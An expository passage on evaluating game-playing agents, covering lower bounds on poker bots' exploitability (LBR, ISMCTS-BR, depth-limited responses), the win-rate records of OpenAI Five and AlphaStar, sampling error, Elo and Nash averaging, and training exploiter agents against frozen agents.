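Each setting is a legal opponent, so each figure is a valid lower bound on a bot's exploitability, and the largest figure for a bot is the tightest. Act1 has the smallest maximum, 3,302 ± 122 mb/g, so with 97.5% confidence every bot loses more than 3,180 mb/g to its worst-case opponent, compared with 750 mb/g for a bot that folds every hand.

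The Hyperborean results also suggest that most of the weakness came from grouping hands rather than from mistranslating unfamiliar bets. LBR still won 4,743 and 4,789 mb/g when it used only the bet sizes in the bots' own abstract games, which left them nothing to translate.

### How far the bound depends on the settings

Slumbot's measured loss ranges from 522 to 4,020 mb/g, although its strategy is the same in every setting. Someone who ran only the first setting would conclude that Slumbot might well be safer than always folding.

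LBR can win less when it has more options. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 1,048 mb/g when it could only fold or call, but 619 mb/g when it could also choose among 56 bet sizes in every round. A true best response could never do worse with more options, but LBR is greedy. It bets large amounts early, before it has much information about the bot's hand, or makes the bot fold when the pot would have grown.

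For example, against a player who always calls, the best response waits until all the shared cards are out, then goes all-in if it is more likely than not to win. It bets 200 big blinds in half the games and wins three-quarters of those bets, for an average of $200\times\tfrac12\times(\tfrac34-\tfrac14)=50$ big blinds per game. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes one half, even if most of the shared cards are still to come, and wins only 34 per game. It wins 49 if it must call through the first two rounds, and 50 if it can bet only in the last.

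LBR can even lose to an exploitable bot. Lisý and Bowling also tested a very large strategy that distinguished every hand but considered only pot-sized and all-in bets, with stacks of 100 big blinds. LBR lost 536 mb/g when it used the same two bet sizes. The game restricted to those sizes was small enough for Lisý and Bowling to calculate that an exact best response would have won 90 mb/g. When LBR could choose among 56 sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mb/g from the same bot, because the bot translated unfamiliar bets badly.

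Timbers and colleagues cite another case where LBR's result against one fixed strategy ranged from a loss of 867 mb/g to a win of 46 mb/g, depending on the bets it could make. An LBR figure therefore means little without its settings, and comparing bots requires running LBR against each one with several settings.

### Learning a best response

LBR's assumption about later play is also specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues wanted a method that would work in other games and learn what happens later instead of assuming it.

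Freezing the tested agent leaves only one player to optimise, as in the exact calculation. Finding a best response to it is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines a neural network with *information-set Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores many possible continuations of a game from what one player can see. To choose an action, it repeats the following steps:

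1. Calculate the exact probability of each hidden hand from the frozen agent's strategy, as LBR does, and draw one hand at random.
2. Play forward from there. The frozen agent's actions come from its own strategy. The responder favours actions that have done well so far, that the network recommends, or that the search has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a position that is new to the search, ask the network for its expected result, and use that to update the averages for the actions that led there.

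After many repetitions, the responder chooses its action according to how often the search tried each one. The network then trains on these choices and on the results of the games, and this training improves the next searches.

The drawn hand must not directly influence the responder's decisions, so the search pools its results for all positions that look the same to the responder. If it kept them apart, the responder would learn to play as though it could see the other player's cards, and its winnings would no longer be a valid bound. The search must also draw hidden hands with the right probabilities. Earlier versions did not, so they would not have converged to a best response even with unlimited searching.

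### Checks against known answers

Researchers can check an approximate method on strategies whose exploitability is already known. Against an agent that moves at random, ISMCTS-BR won 98% of what an exact best response would win in Leduc poker, 90% in limit hold'em, and between 95% and 99% in small versions of the card game Goofspiel and the pursuit game Scotland Yard. Timbers and colleagues also ran CFR+ for only ten rounds to produce more sensible but still flawed opponents. ISMCTS-BR found between 94.9% and 99.9% of these opponents' exploitability.

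In limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR found 90% of the exact value against random play, compared with 65% for LBR. LBR was slightly better against a player who always calls (99% to 97%), the one opponent whose behaviour matches LBR's assumption. In no-limit hold'em, a player who mixes calls and raises at random lost 47.9 big blinds per game to ISMCTS-BR and 24.4 to the best version of LBR.

The amount of training needed to beat a strategy is a rough guide to how hard its weakness is to find, which the final score doesn't show. In Leduc poker, always folding has an exploitability of 1 and the strategy from seven iterations of CFR+ has 1.01, but ISMCTS-BR took noticeably longer to learn to beat the CFR+ strategy.

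These checks do not show that the method finds most of a strong agent's exploitability in a large game. The opponents whose exact exploitability is known are either very simple or play small games, and nobody knows the exact value in the cases where the method is most needed.

### Three responders against the same Slumbot

ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mb/g from Slumbot using pot-sized and all-in bets in every round. LBR won 522 and 763 mb/g in the two tests where it did not have to wait until the third round. Timbers and colleagues took ISMCTS-BR's higher score as a sign that the learned method needs less hand-tuning.

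The comparison is flawed because the two tests used different versions of Slumbot. Timbers and colleagues had rebuilt the 2016 bot from data files supplied by its author. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, obtained the same files and ran LBR on them. LBR won 1,388 ± 150 mb/g, so ISMCTS-BR had no clear advantage over it. Making LBR wait for two rounds, which had greatly raised its winnings in 2016, no longer helped. The 4,020 from 2016 and the 1,259 from the learned method therefore cannot be compared as estimates of the same quantity.

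Milec and colleagues won more than either, 1,774 ± 137 mb/g, with a *depth-limited best response*. This method looks a fixed number of actions ahead using the opponent's actual strategy, then assumes that both players will play perfectly. If its values for perfect play are accurate, it always earns at least the game value. LBR has no such guarantee. In Leduc poker, LBR could no longer win anything against the strategy produced by 34 rounds of CFR, even though that strategy was still exploitable.

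Assuming perfect play beyond the depth limit can make a responder miss an opponent's mistakes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with a tiny game of Battleships, in which each player hides one single-square ship on a 2×2 board. The opponent always shoots at the top-left corner last, so a player who moves first and hides the ship there wins every game. A responder that looks one or two opposing moves ahead earns only the game value of 0.25, because it models the opponent's later shots as perfect play. It needs three moves of lookahead to find the winning square. The paper's method instead estimates later results by playing games against the opponent's real strategy, and it needs only one move of lookahead.

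Searching deeper does not always give a better bound. A deeper search may find an early mistake by the opponent and steer play towards it, and miss a part of the game where the opponent makes a much larger one.

### What a failed search shows

Any amount a responder wins is a proven loss for the tested strategy. If the responder doesn't win, either the strategy has little to exploit or the responder didn't find the weakness, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

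In the first version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues describe a case where their responder failed for reasons that had little to do with the agent's strength. They trained a chess program in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of board games, and set the responder against copies saved at different points of its training. The responder learned to beat the copy saved after 50,000 training steps, but not those saved after 100,000 or more, even though the chess program was still weak. Its network alone could not beat the lowest level of the chess engine Stockfish, and even with search it could not get past level 5. The responder probably failed because it began with random play and never won a game, so it had no successes to learn from. Timbers and colleagues suggest starting it from a network trained on the agent's own games.

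Draws and partial wins make it easier for a responder to learn. In poker, for example, it can learn to lose fewer chips before it learns to win any. In a game with only wins and losses, the first win may be the hardest step. ISMCTS-BR did better in Go, where it eventually beat an AlphaZero-style agent in most games.

A responder's failure to exploit an agent is better evidence of low exploitability if the same responder, with the same settings and budget, has found weaknesses in comparable agents. The evidence is stronger still if several different kinds of responder have failed, but even then it does not establish an upper bound.

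### Access and cost

All these responders need access to the tested agent's strategy. LBR needs the probability of each action for every hand the agent might hold, which ordinary match records do not contain. ISMCTS-BR needs the same information to sample hidden hands, and it also queries the strategy throughout its search.

If an agent returns only an action, a researcher can still estimate its probabilities by querying it many times in the same situation or by training a second network to imitate it. These estimates probably lead to a poorer response, but the bound remains valid as long as the responder is scored in games against the real agent. Lisý and Bowling tried sampling on the large strategy with two bet sizes, after changing it to translate bets at random. LBR still won 1,981 ± 224 mb/g with only ten samples for each set of probabilities.

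LBR's running time depends on how quickly the bot can compute its actions. With $n$ bet sizes, a game may take up to $1{,}326n+1$ times as much computing as ordinary play, because LBR queries the bot's strategy for every possible hand after every bet it considers. For ten bet sizes, the factor is 13,261. For bots that solve part of the game as they play, it falls to about $n+1$, because one solution covers all their possible hands. In the 2016 tests, a batch of 1,000 games with 56 bet sizes took up to eight hours.

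Learning a response takes much more computation. Each of the published ISMCTS-BR experiments used roughly 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four to train the network, and a new agent requires new training. In Leduc poker, an exact best response takes 30 microseconds, while the learned method took 150 seconds, five million times as long. Timbers and colleagues recommend the exact calculation wherever it is feasible, and see no reason to avoid LBR in poker.

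### DeepStack and later bots that search

*DeepStack* (2017) describes a bot that solves a small game each time it has to act, rather than storing a complete strategy. The small game starts from the actual cards and bets and extends no further than the end of the betting round, and a neural network estimates the value of what follows. The bot won 492 mb/g against 33 professional players over 44,852 games.

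LBR could not beat DeepStack. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of DeepStack's developers, gives the results for four settings, next to those for the large strategy with two bet sizes. Positive numbers are LBR's winnings in mb/g.

| How LBR plays | Large strategy with two bet sizes | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|
| Folds or calls in every round | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
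| Calls for two rounds, then may also bet the pot or all-in | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| Calls for two rounds, then has 56 bet sizes | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| Has 56 bet sizes in the second round only | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

The older strategy's trouble with unfamiliar bets shows up only in the last two rows. In the first two, the bots look equally safe. DeepStack also passes the tests in the last two rows, which fits its design, because it puts the opponent's actual bet into the game it solves and so doesn't need to translate it. Changing the bets that DeepStack itself considered made no clear difference to the result.

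The developers concluded that DeepStack either is much less exploitable than earlier bots or has weaknesses that only a responder looking further ahead can find. The tests rule out the large, easily found losses that LBR exposed in the 2016 bots, but they don't show how much a stronger responder would win.

A theorem in *DeepStack* comes closer to an upper bound. If the network's errors are below $\epsilon$ and the bot runs $T$ iterations of CFR per decision, its exploitability is at most $k_1\epsilon+k_2/\sqrt{T}$. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend only on the game, so a more accurate network or more iterations would lower the bound. But the theorem assumes that the bot considers every legal action. To act within about five seconds, DeepStack considers only two or three bet sizes besides all-in, so the theorem does not cover the bot that played the professionals.

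*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, a bot that uses search both to train its network and to play. LBR lost 881 mb/g to ReBeL and 383 to DeepStack when it called in the first two betting rounds and then used pot-sized and all-in bets. Both results give the same lower bound on exploitability, zero, so they do not show that ReBeL is less exploitable than DeepStack. The larger loss means only that LBR's mistakes lost more against ReBeL.

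ReBeL's developers measured exploitability in smaller games. One was a version of no-limit hold'em in which both players check or call through the first two betting rounds. With one set of four shared cards, ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy produced by 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. Top poker bots typically use 100 to 1,000 iterations.

Recent work mostly follows the same division, measuring exploitability in small games and match results in large ones. In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) let an agent continue training during play from the position it has reached. In small games, this greatly reduced the exploitability of weak strategies and barely harmed strong ones. In a large version of Battleships, they report a win rate of over 80% against the same agent without the extra training. The version of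 ReBeL in *BluffJAX* plays only hold'em, so the paper leaves it out of the exploitability tests and scores it by matches against another copy of ReBeL.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) calls GTO Wizard AI, a commercial bot that computes its strategy during play, the strongest no-limit agent, based on a 2022 match in which it beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mb/g over 150,000 games. Milec and colleagues' depth-limited responder won about nine times as much from its version of Slumbot, because it had access to Slumbot's strategy and played to exploit it. GTO Wizard AI's margin is large for a bot that aims at an equilibrium, but it does not bound how much a similar responder could win from GTO Wizard AI.

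The settings chosen for a match can also make win rate and exploitability measure different strategies. Fan and Farina computed exact exploitability in liar's dice from their network's unaltered action probabilities. For no-limit hold'em matches against Slumbot, they sharpened the probabilities so that the agent nearly always chose its preferred actions. Sharpening removes unlikely blunders but also makes an agent more predictable, so its win rate may rise against a fixed bot that does not exploit that predictability.

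*Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) applies LBR to a new no-limit bot that plays directly from a network, without search. After four days of training, the bot was level with Slumbot over 900,000 games, at 13.5 ± 36.7 mb/g. The paper gives an LBR value of −1,623 ± 159 mb/g. By the usual convention this would be LBR's result, meaning the test found no weakness. But the paper plots it with the Slumbot matches as head-to-head performance. If it is the bot's result, a worst-case opponent wins at least 1.6 big blinds per game, more than twice what the bot would lose by always folding.

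## Reading a win rate against chosen opponents

Researchers can measure a win rate just by playing games and counting the results. But the win rate means little unless the reader knows who the opponents were, whether they could practise against the agent, and which parts of the game the organisers left out. The reader also needs to know how many games the agent played and how the organisers counted unfinished ones. OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, both played well-known matches against people that show why these details matter.

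### OpenAI Five against professionals

In Dota 2, each of the ten players controls a character called a hero, and each team of five tries to destroy the main building in the other team's base. These were OpenAI Five's main public tests:

| Date | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Five players in the 99.95th percentile | Won 2–1 |
| Late August 2018, at The International | paiN Gaming, then a team of Chinese stars | Lost both games |
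| 13 April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | Won 2–0 |
| 18–21 April 2019 | Any team that signed up | Won 7,215, lost 42 |

The first match shows how much can depend on the choice of heroes. Before each game, the program estimated its chance of winning from the two line-ups. The estimates were 95% and 76.2% for the first two games, and the program won both (OpenAI, 2018). For the third game, the audience chose the program's heroes and deliberately picked bad ones. The estimate fell to 2.9%, and the program lost to the same five people.

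Later that month, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the annual world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) lists three changes since the earlier match. The opponents were much better, a third party supplied the line-ups, and each team had one courier instead of five. Couriers bring items to the heroes, and the extra ones had let Five attack constantly by delivering a steady supply of healing items. The program had trained with a single courier for only six days. OpenAI did not blame the courier change for the losses, but two games are too few to separate the effects of the three changes.

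By April 2019 OpenAI Five had used eight times as much training compute, and it beat OG in two straight games. Alex Irpan notes in a blog post on the match that one ranking placed OG only about eleventh in the world at the time, although OpenAI also announced that Five had beaten three other professional teams 2–0 in private matches. The OG player N0tail said afterwards that his team would take at least one game out of five, and would win very reliably if it could play 50. OpenAI retired Five from competition that month, so nobody tested his prediction.

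All these matches used a restricted version of Dota 2. By 2019 players could choose from only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and Berner and colleagues also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Seventeen heroes make 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with about 168 million for the full set. An OpenAI team member posting on Reddit as nadipity said the team began with the heroes it thought easiest for the program to learn, so the 17 were not a random sample. OpenAI spent several weeks training the program with up to 25 heroes, but its play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players (OpenAI, 2019).

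The human players faced the same restrictions, so they could not use any winning strategy that needed one of the other 100 heroes. Neither a win rate nor an exploitability figure from the restricted game applies to the full game.

### What the Arena's 99.4% counts

OpenAI opened the five-player program to the public in the Arena to find out whether it had weaknesses similar to those of an earlier bot. OpenAI had built that bot in 2017 for one-against-one games, and it beat top professionals. At an event described in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, players then played more than 1,000 games against the bot, trying to beat it any way they could, and found three kinds of exploit. In one, the player repeatedly lured the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase.

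Over four days, OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 99.4% of them and lost 42, to 29 different teams. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won. Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins because people often quit when they were losing, sometimes as soon as both sides had chosen heroes. They add that a small number probably ended for technical or personal reasons.

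Without the abandoned games, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The win rate hardly changes, but the loss rate rises from 0.6% to 1.0%. Leaving out the abandoned games probably understates the program's strength, since it would likely have won most of them.

The 99.4% figure is the share of games the program won, although Berner and colleagues also describe it as the share of human players the program defeated. Among the teams that played against the program, 99.1% never won a game.

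The average team played only 2.3 games, which left little time to learn how the program played. One team won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, it used the same plan throughout. Its players avoided group fights and attacked along one of the map's three lanes. They killed the program's soldiers before they reached the human base, which made its buildings much harder to damage. They used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape and to attack buildings. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so it could not adapt to a winning plan.

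A team with an even chance in each game would win ten in a row about once in 1,000 attempts. The plan therefore probably gave this team better than even odds against an agent that won 99.4% of its games overall. The ten losses lowered the agent's overall win rate by only 0.14 percentage points.

GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that players worked together to catalogue the bot's weaknesses, but quotes OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that nobody found an exploit that was easy to carry out. The 115 players who beat the bot had an average matchmaking rating of 6,500, when about 5,000 was enough for the 95th percentile.

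After the Arena, Berner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a much stronger opponent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of their code. They wanted to check how much time they had saved by modifying Five as they went. Rerun learned by self-play and was not designed to exploit Five, but it won more than 98% of their games. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the two agents played each side of the map equally often, Five's exploitability is at least 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

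The agent won 99.4% of its games against the public but was close to maximally exploitable. Both are true because no public player was as good as Rerun.

### AlphaStar and anonymous opponents

AlphaStar's first matches gave its opponents almost no chance to learn its weaknesses. In December 2018 it beat two StarCraft II professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. StarCraft II players choose one of three races with different units, and TLO was not playing his usual one. AlphaStar could play only one race, on one map. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that AlphaStar was a set of agents with different strategies, and that the two players faced a different agent in each of their 11 games, counting a later match, so a weakness that MaNa noticed in one game might not have been there in the next.

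The early agents also saw every revealed part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. Korzekwa found that in every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it reached nearly 500 or more actions per minute over five seconds of combat. Professionals usually peaked at about 200 to 350 in combat. Part of the 10–0 score is therefore probably due to faster control rather than better strategy.

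On 24 January 2019, MaNa played a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera, and won by exploiting how poorly it handled its units. This version had trained for half as long as the ones that had beaten him. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training explain most of the loss, but all the agents may have had such flaws, and MaNa may have needed six games to find one. A single game against a changed agent is not enough to decide between these explanations.

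In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues ran their final test of AlphaStar on the game's public ladder, an online system that matches players of similar strength. They tested one agent for each race at three stages of training. The first version played 30 games per race and the second played 60. The final version, which now used a camera view and had stricter speed limits, played 30 games per race, or 90 in all. Its ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 put it above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server. That server had about 90,000 ranked players, so up to 180 could still have had higher ratings.

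The 99.8% is a ranking percentile, not a win rate. Because the ladder matches stronger players with stronger opponents, even an excellent player may win only slightly more than half of their games.

AlphaStar's opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment, but they did not know which of their games were against it. It used anonymous accounts, and the final version used several to avoid identification. Someone who recognised AlphaStar could have watched its earlier games, prepared a counter-strategy and tried it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues stopped the second test early, after 50 games, because the program's anonymity had broken down. They state that the ladder games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

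Human professionals can usually study their opponents. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) recall in *Leveling the Playing Field* that the chess champion Garry Kasparov thought IBM should have released earlier games by its program Deep Blue before he played against it. They ask whether a fair contest should let people review many of a program's games, or even its source code.

AlphaStar's published games suggest that preparation would have helped its opponents. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) analyzes the 90 final games and finds that AlphaStar nearly always used the same strategies for each race. As Zerg, it opened by building a second base and then attacked with the same type of unit in 93.3% of its games. It had learned to defend against a common surprise attack in which the opponent secretly builds cannons near its base, but it lost to a player who protected the cannon by squeezing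 it between two other buildings. In another game, it kept attacking units it could not see and never built the unit that would have revealed them.

These are individual games, so they do not show how often a prepared opponent would win. MaNa, quoted in DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

### Sampling error

Even with a fixed group of opponents, a short run of games leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an agent wins all $n$ of its games. If its true loss rate is $p$ and the games are independent, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting the chance to 5% gives the largest loss rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence:

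$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, but the exact formula is better for small $n$. It shows that the results are compatible with a loss rate of up to 26% for AlphaStar, which won ten games in December 2018, and up to 78% for OpenAI Five, which beat OG twice.

The Arena gives an example with more games. GamesBeat reports that it took 459 games for a human team to win. For about that many wins and no losses, the formula gives a loss rate below 0.65%. The final loss rate was 0.58%.

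The bound holds only for the same mix of opponents. If a tenth of the Arena's games had been against teams that knew the plan that won ten games, and those teams had won three-quarters of them, the loss rate would have been about 8%. More games against the original mix would have made the 0.58% estimate more precise, but would not have shown that the loss rate could rise this much against other opponents.

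Rare opponents are also easy to miss. If one opponent in 20 uses a strategy that beats the agent, there is a 21% chance that nobody uses it in 30 games. If a strategy turns up once in 1,000 games, an evaluation needs about 3,000 games to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The usual calculation for 42 losses in 7,257 games gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4% to 0.8% for the loss rate. This interval is too narrow because the calculation assumes that the games are independent, but ten of the losses were to one team. A better calculation would account for differences between teams.

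Ratings have sampling error too. Vinyals and colleagues estimated AlphaStar's ratings with a formula in which a player's chance of winning depends on the rating difference divided by 568. Under that formula, 30 games against equally rated opponents give a standard error of about 130 points, so the 95% interval extends about 255 points in each direction. The 227-point gap between AlphaStar's two best races could therefore easily be due to chance.

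### Elo ratings and cycles

Ratings are meant to solve the problem that different players face different opponents. The best-known system is Elo, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess. It gives each player $i$ a single number $r_i$ and predicts the chance that $i$ beats $j$ from the difference between their numbers:

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

Equal ratings predict 50%, a lead of 200 points predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, by more if the result was a surprise. If $S_{ij}$ is 1 for a win by $i$ and 0 for a loss, the update is

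$$r_i\leftarrow r_i+\eta\,(S_{ij}-\hat p_{ij})$$

where $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32.

A single number per player cannot represent intransitivity. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. Suppose A beats B with probability $w$, B beats C with probability $w$, and C beats A with probability $w$. If each pair plays once, each player's expected number of wins is $w+(1-w)=1$. Equal ratings also predict $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ win, so all three players get the same rating. Elo then predicts 50% for every match, even if $w$ is 100% and every result is certain.

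Tuyls and colleagues found a cycle among three programs for the board game Go, and Balduzzi and colleagues later checked how well Elo predicted the results of games between them. Two of the programs were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one using a value network to judge positions and the other using a policy network to suggest moves. The third was a rival program called Zen.

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction |
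|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. Balduzzi and colleagues also tried a multidimensional version of Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles, and its ratings gave the right favourite in all three.

Cycles also appeared among the agents that DeepMind trained alongside AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles of three agents in which each agent won at least 70% of its games against the next. Nearly all of these cycles included an agent trained to find weaknesses in the others.

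An agent's Elo rating also depends on which other agents are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. If someone enters a second copy of C, B has two easy opponents, and its average win rate rises from 50% to 66%. A now has two difficult opponents, and its average drops to 34%. Nothing about A or B has changed, but B's Elo rating is now higher than A's. A developer could raise an agent's rating in the same way by entering many copies of an opponent it beats.

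### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy for redundant agents is Nash averaging, which lets the results themselves decide how much each opponent should count. It works as follows:

1. Record the results of every pair of agents as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. An even match scores 0, and a 99% chance of winning scores 4.6.
2. Treat the resulting table as a new zero-sum game, in which two players each choose an agent and receive its log-odds against the other player's choice.
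3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against the equilibrium mix.

In the cycle of A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of one third, and all three score 0. Adding a second copy of C splits C's third into two sixths. B's score is then $-4.6/3+4.6/6+4.6/6=0$, and the other agents' scores also stay at 0. If one agent beats all the rest, it gets all the weight, and the method measures how well each agent does against that agent.

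*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used the method to choose test opponents from ten trained teams in a simulated football game. The method gave weight to only three teams, which formed a cycle. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B 71.1% against C, and C 65.3% against A. Elo rated B the best team in the tournament and A only fifth, and would have predicted that B beats A 62% of the time.

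Nash averaging accounts only for the agents in the pool. In the earlier example of opponents who always throw rock or always throw scissors, it gives all the weight to always-rock because nobody in that pool plays paper. For the same reason, the equilibrium of AlphaStar's training pool can show that recent agents beat older ones, but not how they would do against a strategy that no agent had learned. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its data and recommend using it with a diverse set of agents.

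Nash averages can also change abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three agents in which A and B both score 0 as long as A loses to C very slightly more often than it wins. Once A wins slightly more often, it gets all the weight, and B's score drops to about −1.5, equivalent to winning 18% of its games, even though B's own results have hardly changed. With a few dozen games per pair, sampling error alone could determine which score B gets.

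*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also reports counter-intuitive effects from ignoring copies, and instead proposes voting methods that treat each task as a voter ranking the agents. It notes that extra copies can still distort multidimensional Elo. Despite plain Elo's problems, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes it as widely used, including to rank language models in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers.

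### When a win rate is the right measure

Measuring a win rate takes far less computing power than finding an approximate best response. On the public ladder, each AlphaStar agent ran on a single consumer graphics card and played against volunteers. Timbers and colleagues' learned responders needed more than 100 specialised chips per experiment. People can play against an agent without knowing how it chooses its actions, so outsiders can measure its win rate even if its developer keeps the strategy secret.

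A win rate can also directly estimate how well an agent will do against the opponents it is likely to meet. A company that wants a practice partner for ordinary Dota players has little reason to care about Rerun, since none of its customers can play like it. If the test opponents are a fair sample of future ones, the average result is what the company needs, and its sampling error is easy to estimate.

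That condition can fail once people have a reason to study the agent. A winning plan can spread from one team to thousands, after which the old average no longer describes the agent's opponents. An evaluator can prepare for this at little extra cost by inviting some opponents to play many games against the same fixed agent, giving them access to its past games and offering a prize for beating it. Reporting their results separately would show whether practice helps, which the Arena's overall average could not show.

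## Training an adversary against an agent that usually wins

Researchers can freeze an agent, so that it no longer learns, and train a second program, called an adversary, whose only reward comes from beating the frozen agent. The adversary is an approximate best response, so its winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

Most game-playing agents learn by self-play, in which both sides are copies of the same program and both keep changing. If the copies misjudge the same kind of position, neither exploits the other's mistakes, and training may never correct them. Self-play can also cycle, because a program that learns to beat its latest copy may forget how to beat an older one. An adversary only has to beat one opponent, which doesn't change during training.

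### AlphaStar's exploiters

DeepMind built adversaries into AlphaStar's training. Vinyals and colleagues trained 12 agents together for 44 days in a system they called a league. They regularly saved frozen copies of the agents as new opponents, and by the end the league had almost 900 players. The 12 agents had three different roles:

| Role | Agents | Opponents | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | The latest main agents (35% of games), all saved players (50%), and past exploiters or saved main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
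| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents | Whenever the league saves a copy of it |
| League exploiter | 6 | All saved players | With 25% probability when the league saves a copy of it |

The league saved a main exploiter once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when its time ran out. It saved a league exploiter once that exploiter won 70% of its games against every saved player, or when its time ran out. A reset returned an exploiter to a network that had only learned to imitate human players, so it had to search for a weakness from scratch instead of refining its last strategy. A main exploiter that won less than 20% of its games played half of them against saved copies of the main agents, because it could learn little from losing constantly.

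Main agents met difficult opponents more often than easy ones. If $x$ is an agent's win rate against a saved player, the league chose that player with probability proportional to $(1-x)^k$, where $k$ controls how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With $k=2$, a player that wins half its games against the agent is chosen 25 times as often as one that wins a tenth of them. This pushes the agent to improve its worst results within the league rather than its average.

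To measure how much the exploiters helped, Vinyals and colleagues ran smaller leagues with one race on one map. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. By the paper's rating formula, an agent with that 284-point advantage should win 76% of games. The researchers also compared entire leagues by letting each choose a mix of its agents to play against the other and calculating the score at equilibrium. This score, which they use to measure exploitability, rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62% with the same additions.

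Another of these tests shows that a high Elo rating can hide a weakness. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1,519, nearly as high as the 1,540 for training that also included saved opponents. But its lowest win rate against its own past versions averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% when training included saved opponents.

The exploiters made the main agents more robust against the opponents in these tests, but those opponents all came from DeepMind's own training runs, and some were league exploiters from the full league. Over the 44 days, the main exploiters gradually became less successful, while the main agents improved against a separate set of agents trained to follow 17 chosen strategies. Vinyals and colleagues interpret both trends as signs of growing robustness.

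An exploiter's success rate can also fall because the remaining weaknesses are harder to find. Each main exploiter had limited time between resets and always started from human-like play, so it could miss a weakness that needed longer training or a very unusual style. The exploits it found don't reliably show the finished agents' weaknesses, because the main agents later trained against those exploits. To measure the remaining weaknesses, researchers would have to freeze the finished agents and train new adversaries against them. The paper reports no such test, but other researchers have tested Go programs this way.

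### Two Go agents and the problem of dead stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. A player captures a group of opposing stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, too many to compute an exact best response.

In the 2022 version of their paper, Timbers and colleagues trained their learned responder, ISMCTS-BR, against two agents modelled on AlphaZero. The standard agent learned to estimate its chances from the final results of games, while the modified agent learned from its own estimates 25 moves later. The standard agent won 23.25% of the games between them, a deficit of 207 Elo points. Yet the responder won about 20% of its games against the standard agent and 40% against the modified one. Timbers and colleagues concluded that the standard agent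 was less exploitable, even though it lost the match.

The responder's results suggest only that the standard agent was harder for this method to beat. A responder that wins less than half its games loses on average, so neither a 20% nor a 40% win rate gives a positive lower bound on exploitability. The match between the agents gives a better bound, because the modified agent is also a legal opponent. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the agents played each colour equally often, the standard agent's exploitability is at least 0.7675 − 0.2325 = 0.535.

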